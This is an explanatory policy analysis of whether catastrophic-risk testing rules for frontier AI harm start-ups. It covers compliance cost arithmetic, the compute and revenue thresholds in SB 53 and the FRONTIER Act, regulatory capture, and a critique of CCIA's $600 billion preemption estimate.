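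The donors have reason to want a federal law, because the state laws they dislike stay in force if Congress passes nothing. But a national standard could require almost anything, or it could follow Andreessen Horowitz's own roadmap and require no testing for catastrophic risk.

Leading the Future's support for Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, suggests that some of its candidates would accept more than that. In May the group backed him in his primary and praised "proven legislative champions" who had shown leadership on AI. Two days after the primary, Obernolte published a draft of the Great American AI Act, which combined preemption with independent assessments. The group may have supported him because it could accept that combination, or because it expected preemption and did not know how strict the rest of the draft would be.

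## Do testing rules harm start-ups? Cost estimates, surveys and economic theory

The investors who paid for much of Leading the Future say they are defending start-ups. Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the greatest threat to young technology companies. They wrote that successful firms, once start-ups, try to "pull the rope ladder up behind them" by lobbying for rules that newcomers cannot meet.

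For catastrophic-risk testing, this amounts to claiming that testing rules cost small companies more than large ones, and that large developers support the rules for that reason. Either claim could be true without the other. Rules backed by a company that sincerely fears AI could still hurt start-ups, and a company could back rules in order to hurt start-ups but be wrong about their effect.

### Why fixed costs weigh more on small firms

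A *fixed cost* stays about the same however much a company sells. A developer with ten customers and one with ten million would both need lawyers to read a new law and someone to write a safety framework. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, Perault and McCune, who run AI policy and government affairs at Andreessen Horowitz, contrast five people in a garage with a trillion-dollar company that has a thousand-person compliance team.

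The table shows the effect for two assumed costs, $1 million a year for a compliance audit and $10 million a year for continuing independent assessment. Both are round numbers for illustration, and real fees could be much higher or lower.

| Annual revenue | $1 million audit | $10 million assessment |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | 20% of revenue | 200% |
| $500 million | 0.2% | 2% |
| $5 billion | 0.02% | 0.2% |

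The smallest company would spend a fifth of its revenue on the audit, a thousand times the largest company's share. If every developer had to hire an auditor, the argument that testing rules harm start-ups would be very strong.

But revenue is a poor guide to what a young AI developer can afford, because investors often pay for most of its work. *SB 53 FAQs*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum about an earlier version of the California bill, cites expert estimates that a training run at the bill's threshold would cost in the high tens of millions of dollars. If the run cost $80 million, a $1 million audit would add 1.25% to that cost.

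CCIA also argues that if fifty states write different rules, a company may have to pay some of its fixed costs fifty times. This too would hurt small companies most, although CCIA mainly represents large ones.

### Raising rivals' costs and regulatory capture

Economists call the strategy that Andreessen and Horowitz describe *raising rivals' costs*. Suppose a rule costs a large developer $10 million a year but drives a smaller competitor out of business, and the competitor's customers then bring the large developer $50 million a year in extra profit. The large developer gains $40 million a year, even though the rule raises its own costs. A company following this strategy should want duties with high fixed costs, oppose exemptions for its rivals and prefer duties that it already carries out.

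*Regulatory capture* happens when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees, often because it depends on that industry for information and staff. A company that expects to capture its regulator should care more about who writes the detailed standards than about how strict the law looks. McCune and Perault, in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, describe how this could happen with testing. In their scenario, the ten largest laboratories devise the benchmarks, a regulator approves them, and a start-up then has to pass tests that its competitors designed. They think even a voluntary scheme could put start-ups that cannot afford certification at a disadvantage, if certified companies got protection from lawsuits.

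They would consider a system in which CAISI offered a range of benchmarks that start-ups could use at reasonable cost, and customers then judged the results. They oppose a required passing score, which they regard as a licence. This distinction is sensible for competition, but a customer choosing a chatbot has little reason to avoid one that could help a stranger make a weapon.

The market for the most capable models would probably be concentrated even without safety rules. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) explain that training a model is expensive, but serving one more customer costs very little. A developer's average cost therefore falls as it gains customers, which pushes the market towards one or a few producers. They expected much stronger competition among less capable models.

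Vipra and Korinek worried about lobbying by incumbents and about regulatory capture, which they thought market concentration could make worse. They still argued that regulators need to set standards for quality and safety, because customers have less power to punish a bad product when there are few competitors. They also noted that competition can lead developers to release products sooner and spend less on safety research. More start-ups at the frontier could therefore lower prices but increase danger. The Brookings Institution, which discloses funding from Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon, published their paper.

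The theory that incumbents use regulation to raise rivals' costs poorly explains how large companies have responded to state laws. A big legal department can handle fifty sets of rules more easily than a start-up can, so incumbents who wanted to burden newcomers should welcome laws that vary by state. Instead, Google and OpenAI asked in 2025 for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, and Meta complained about the cost of differing state laws.

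The secret testing framework of August 2026 gives more cause to worry about regulatory capture, because Google, OpenAI and Anthropic proposed edits to it. A start-up that later develops a model with strong hacking ability may go through a process that its largest competitors helped to shape.

### Which companies the thresholds cover

Thresholds are the main answer to the fixed-cost argument. The table lists the thresholds in three sets of rules and roughly how many companies meet them as of December 2026.

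| Rule | Training compute | Revenue and spending | Companies probably covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, heavier duties | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual revenue | At least 5 |
| FRONTIER Act, all frontier developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | None | At least 5, plus any start-up that trains such a model |
| FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending, over three years | At least 5 |
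| FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over 10^26 FLOP | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending, over three years | About 5 |
| Anthropic's framework | Over 10^25 FLOP | Over $500 million in annual AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year on AI research and development | At least 6 |

The five are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. Hendrix names them as companies that would have been covered by the draft Great American AI Act, which used the same $500 million revenue threshold as SB 53. They probably meet the FRONTIER Act's criteria as well. The Act counts affiliated companies' revenue from any business, so xAI's total would include SpaceX's rocket revenue. Microsoft and Amazon have more than enough revenue to qualify, and would join the list if they have trained a model above the compute threshold.

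Anthropic's lower compute threshold brings in more companies. The research group Epoch AI listed 33 models, from 12 developers, that it estimated had used at least 10^25 FLOP by about mid-2025. Nvidia is on that list with the other five and easily passes the revenue test. The remaining six include the start-ups Inflection and Mistral, the Saudi oil company Aramco, and three Chinese developers. Some of them might meet the revenue or spending test too, but an American law might not apply to the foreign ones.

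These counts are uncertain because developers seldom publish how much computing power they used. In 2025, *SB 53 FAQs* named OpenAI and xAI as the only companies publicly known to have crossed the bill's compute threshold. Epoch AI estimated that one xAI model and one Anthropic model were above 10^26 and that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was below it. It called the Anthropic figure speculative and gave no figure for some of OpenAI's models. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, its estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. Officials would have the same difficulty unless developers had to disclose how much compute they used.

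Even so, none of the heavier duties applies to a five-person start-up. Perault and McCune have been told that a proposal "just applies to three or five companies", but this does not reassure them, because they want many companies at the frontier, including some that are start-ups now. This is their best argument, because a start-up loses the threshold's protection once it grows past it.

A developer enters the FRONTIER Act's middle tier only after it has spent $1 billion on AI in three years. Three annual audits at the assumed price of $1 million each would add up to 0.3% of that. The top tier starts at $10 billion in spending, and three years of independent assessment at $10 million a year would also come to 0.3%. Audits would have to cost many times more than this to keep a serious competitor out.

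Fines could hurt a newcomer more than a large company. The FRONTIER Act sets a maximum of $1 million per violation per day for most breaches, whatever the company's size. A developer that had just entered the middle tier might have annual revenue of only $17 million, and 17 days of the maximum fine would equal all of it. The same fine would be about 0.3% of annual revenue for a company that earns $5 billion. Anthropic proposed penalties that rise with a company's worldwide revenue, which would be fairer to smaller developers and more expensive for Anthropic.

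### How exempt companies could still be hurt

Many start-ups download an open model and fine-tune it for a particular job. The U.S. House text of the FRONTIER Act could accidentally cover some of them, because it counts the computing used for a model's original training as well as any fine-tuning the developer adds. Suppose a start-up spends $20,000 adapting an open model that another company trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. On one reading, the start-up now has its own frontier model and must publish a report on it and report serious incidents. On another, it is not a frontier developer because it did so little of the training. It would not need an audit on either reading. Congress could remove the doubt by counting only the computing that each company did itself.

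Rules could also reduce the supply of open models. The Act lists releasing a model's weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment. A company already unsure about releasing its weights might keep them private, and start-ups would then have to pay for access. Vipra and Korinek found that open models reduce market concentration but also increase the opportunities for abuse, so having fewer of them could hurt start-ups while improving safety.

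Higher prices are a smaller worry. If a developer with $5 billion in revenue passed on the full cost of a $10 million assessment, its prices would rise by 0.2%. A start-up that spends $1 million a year on access to the model would pay another $2,000.

Losing access to a model would be much worse for start-ups. The restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 in June 2026 interrupted or delayed their access, and some of their competitors may have got GPT-5.6 early as partners. Neither restriction resulted from a testing law, but a power to block releases could cause similar interruptions. There has been little discussion of compensating customers or giving them notice.

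Exempt companies may also fear that the thresholds will fall. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials could only raise them. In California, the Department of Technology reviews the definitions and recommends changes. Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025) lists what the department must consider, including thresholds in international standards and whether outsiders can verify which companies are covered. The EU's threshold is generally 10^25 FLOP, so California's law would cover more models if the state matched it.

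A compute threshold can also cover more companies over time, even if it stays the same, because computing gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, with a range of 61 to 528 for 2030. A law that relied on compute alone would soon cover far more than a handful of companies. A revenue threshold slows this growth, since one company can release many models and most small developers will not earn $500 million.

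Anthropic's suggestion of a capability-based threshold is harder to reconcile with protecting start-ups. If a small company learned to build a dangerous model cheaply, the threshold could bring it under the rules because of what the model can do. That is the right result for public safety, because a pathogen is just as deadly if a start-up's model helped design it. Some conflict between protecting start-ups and protecting the public is unavoidable, and public money for evaluations would reduce it more than an exemption would.

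The last indirect cost comes from a shortage of independent evaluators. Anthropic acknowledged that a mature market for independent evaluation does not yet exist, but wanted developers to hire an evaluator within six months of a law's enactment. Five or six of the richest companies in the world would then compete for a few qualified evaluators. A small developer that wanted an evaluation to reassure a hospital or a bank could face a higher fee or a long wait. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the FRONTIER Act would have Congress's auditors report every year on the market for licensed verifiers. Those reports could include prices and waiting times, which would show whether small companies were having trouble.

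### CCIA's $600 billion estimate

CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimates that the Treasury would gain about $600 billion through 2035 if Congress overrode state AI laws. This is the largest figure in the debate, and Trevor Wagener, CCIA's chief economist, calculated it by adding two amounts.

The smaller figure is $39 billion in savings from cheaper government contracts. Federal agencies spend about $126 billion a year on professional services such as consulting and accounting, or roughly $1.3 trillion over ten years. Wagener assumed that preemption would increase these contractors' use of AI by 20%. CCIA's own research found that AI makes the workers who use it 15% more productive on average. Since 20% of 15% is 3%, the estimated saving is 3% of $1.3 trillion, or $39 billion.

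The other $561 billion is extra tax revenue. Wagener started from a forecast by the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, that AI will raise GDP by 1.5% by 2035. That increase would be worth about $660 billion in 2035 and less in earlier years, for a total of about $3.2 trillion. He then multiplied the total by 17.3%, the share of GDP that the federal government has collected on average.

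Wagener mistakenly credited preemption with everything AI is expected to add to the economy. His comparison would be right only if state laws would otherwise stop AI from adding anything. The Penn Wharton researchers forecast the effect of AI itself and based the speed of adoption on earlier technologies such as the web and cloud computing, as Knowledge at Wharton explains. They also estimated that AI could reduce federal deficits by $400 billion from 2026 to 2035, but warned that it was too early to be confident. CCIA relied on their work, yet its tax gain from removing state laws is 40% larger than their estimate of AI's whole budget gain. The figures are not exactly comparable, because deficits depend on spending as well as taxes.

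The table shows how the total changes if only part of AI's contribution depends on preemption, with the $39 billion for contracts held constant.

| Share of AI's gains that depends on preemption | Extra tax revenue | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100%, as CCIA assumed | $561 billion | $600 billion |
| 50% | $281 billion | $320 billion |
| 20% | $112 billion | $151 billion |
| 10% | $56 billion | $95 billion |

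Halving the assumption nearly halves the total. The 20% row is closest to Wagener's reasoning about contractors. If preemption increased AI use across the economy by 20%, and the benefits grew in proportion, the Treasury would gain about a quarter of what CCIA advertised. No row is supported by evidence, because Wagener did not measure how much any state law had slowed adoption.

Wagener's tax rate is probably too high as well. Axios' *Don't count on AI to fix America's deficit problem* (2026) reports modelling by the Budget Lab at Yale, which found that an AI boom would probably shift income from workers to the owners of machines and software. The top federal rate on wages is 37%, while the corporate rate is 21%, so after such a shift each extra dollar of GDP would bring in less tax than an average dollar does now. Wagener also didn't subtract anything for the fraud, discrimination or accidents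 that state laws might prevent.

Wagener's result depends heavily on his method. His earlier estimate, CCIA's *A Federal Fiscal Case for Pre-Empting Discriminatory State AI Rules* (2025), published six months before, put the gain at up to $269 billion. In the later estimate, the saving on contracts fell from $65 billion to $39 billion because he used a lower figure for productivity. The tax gain rose from $204 billion to $561 billion, mostly because he let the boost to GDP accumulate instead of holding it at $120 billion every year. Letting growth accumulate is more realistic, but it greatly increases the error from crediting all the growth to preemption.

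Even a sound version of the estimate would be weak evidence about the effects of testing rules, because very few state AI laws concern catastrophic risk. Whether Illinois makes OpenAI hire an auditor has little effect on an accounting firm's decision to buy an AI tool. The FRONTIER Act's original preemption clause would have left state laws on the use of AI in place, so it could not have produced most of the savings CCIA hopes for.

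### What surveys can show

Opponents of state laws can more safely quote a figure from the US Chamber of Commerce. Crenshaw, who writes for the Chamber, reports that 65% of small businesses are concerned about rising litigation and compliance costs from conflicting state and local AI laws. The Chamber lobbies for business, so the exact question and the choice of respondents matter. A question that described the laws as "conflicting" and the costs as "rising" would encourage respondents to agree.

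The result also covers the wrong companies for this dispute, since small businesses in general buy AI tools to compete with larger firms and very few will ever train a frontier model. Their worry supports simplifying rules on hiring software or customer data. In an Annenberg survey that Hendrix cites, the same share of Americans, 65%, said the government had done too little to regulate AI, and a small-business owner could easily hold both views.

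The views expressed by founders and AI company employees are harder to generalise from. More than 130 founders signed Y Combinator's letter against SB 1047, but the signatures don't show the views of founders who declined to sign. The OpenAI employees who objected to Greg Brockman's political donations may or may not have been typical of their colleagues.

A more useful survey would separate founders who train large models from those who build on other companies' models. It would describe one duty and its threshold, such as a yearly audit for developers with more than $500 million in revenue, and ask founders what they would do differently if that rule became law. For employees of frontier developers, anonymity would matter most, and the interesting question would be how many support a rule that their employer opposes.

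### Telling concern from commercial interest

Anthropic faces most of the accusations of regulatory capture because it has asked for rules most often. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI* suggests that anyone who hopes regulation will restrain Big Tech should consider why Anthropic wants it, and answers that established firms with large legal departments can manage complicated state laws while start-ups can't. That may be true, but a company that sincerely feared its own technology would also call for regulation, so the request alone doesn't reveal Anthropic's motive.

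Anthropic's and OpenAI's proposals weaken the accusation that they are trying to crush start-ups, because both would exempt them. Anthropic set its revenue and spending thresholds to capture very large developers, and OpenAI asked for a narrowly targeted requirement on the most capable models. The accusation was more plausible in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft were proposing licences for advanced models.

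The defence does not cover competition among the largest companies. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and reports on its models' risks, so a law requiring these would cost it little, while a rival that had done less would have to spend more to comply. But a company sincerely worried about the risks would want the same law, because without one it pays for precautions that its competitors skip. Anthropic could support such laws out of either commercial interest or sincere worry, so more examples of its support would not help to tell the two motives apart.

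A company's positions are better evidence of its sincerity when safety and profit conflict. Anthropic, for example, continued to support a power to block releases after officials had forced it to withdraw its own models. Its request for export limits on certain model weights is not such evidence, because the limits would suit its business. A good test for OpenAI would be whether it accepts the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders as well as the audits.

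It would also help to see how a company reacts when its fortunes change. If Anthropic fell behind its competitors and still asked for the same limits on everyone, it would be much harder to suspect it of trying to protect its lead. Internal documents would be even better evidence. A memo that ranked bills by how much they would cost competitors would be strong evidence of strategy, and a court case or congressional investigation could uncover one.

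The same tests apply to Andreessen Horowitz. If the firm objected only to the burden on small companies, SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold should have removed most of its objection. Yet in 2026 McCune still criticised safety frameworks like those in SB 53, arguing that the companies with the most lawyers can comply most easily. The firm could answer that it is thinking of start-ups that hope to reach the frontier, but it has also invested in OpenAI and xAI, which the law already covers.
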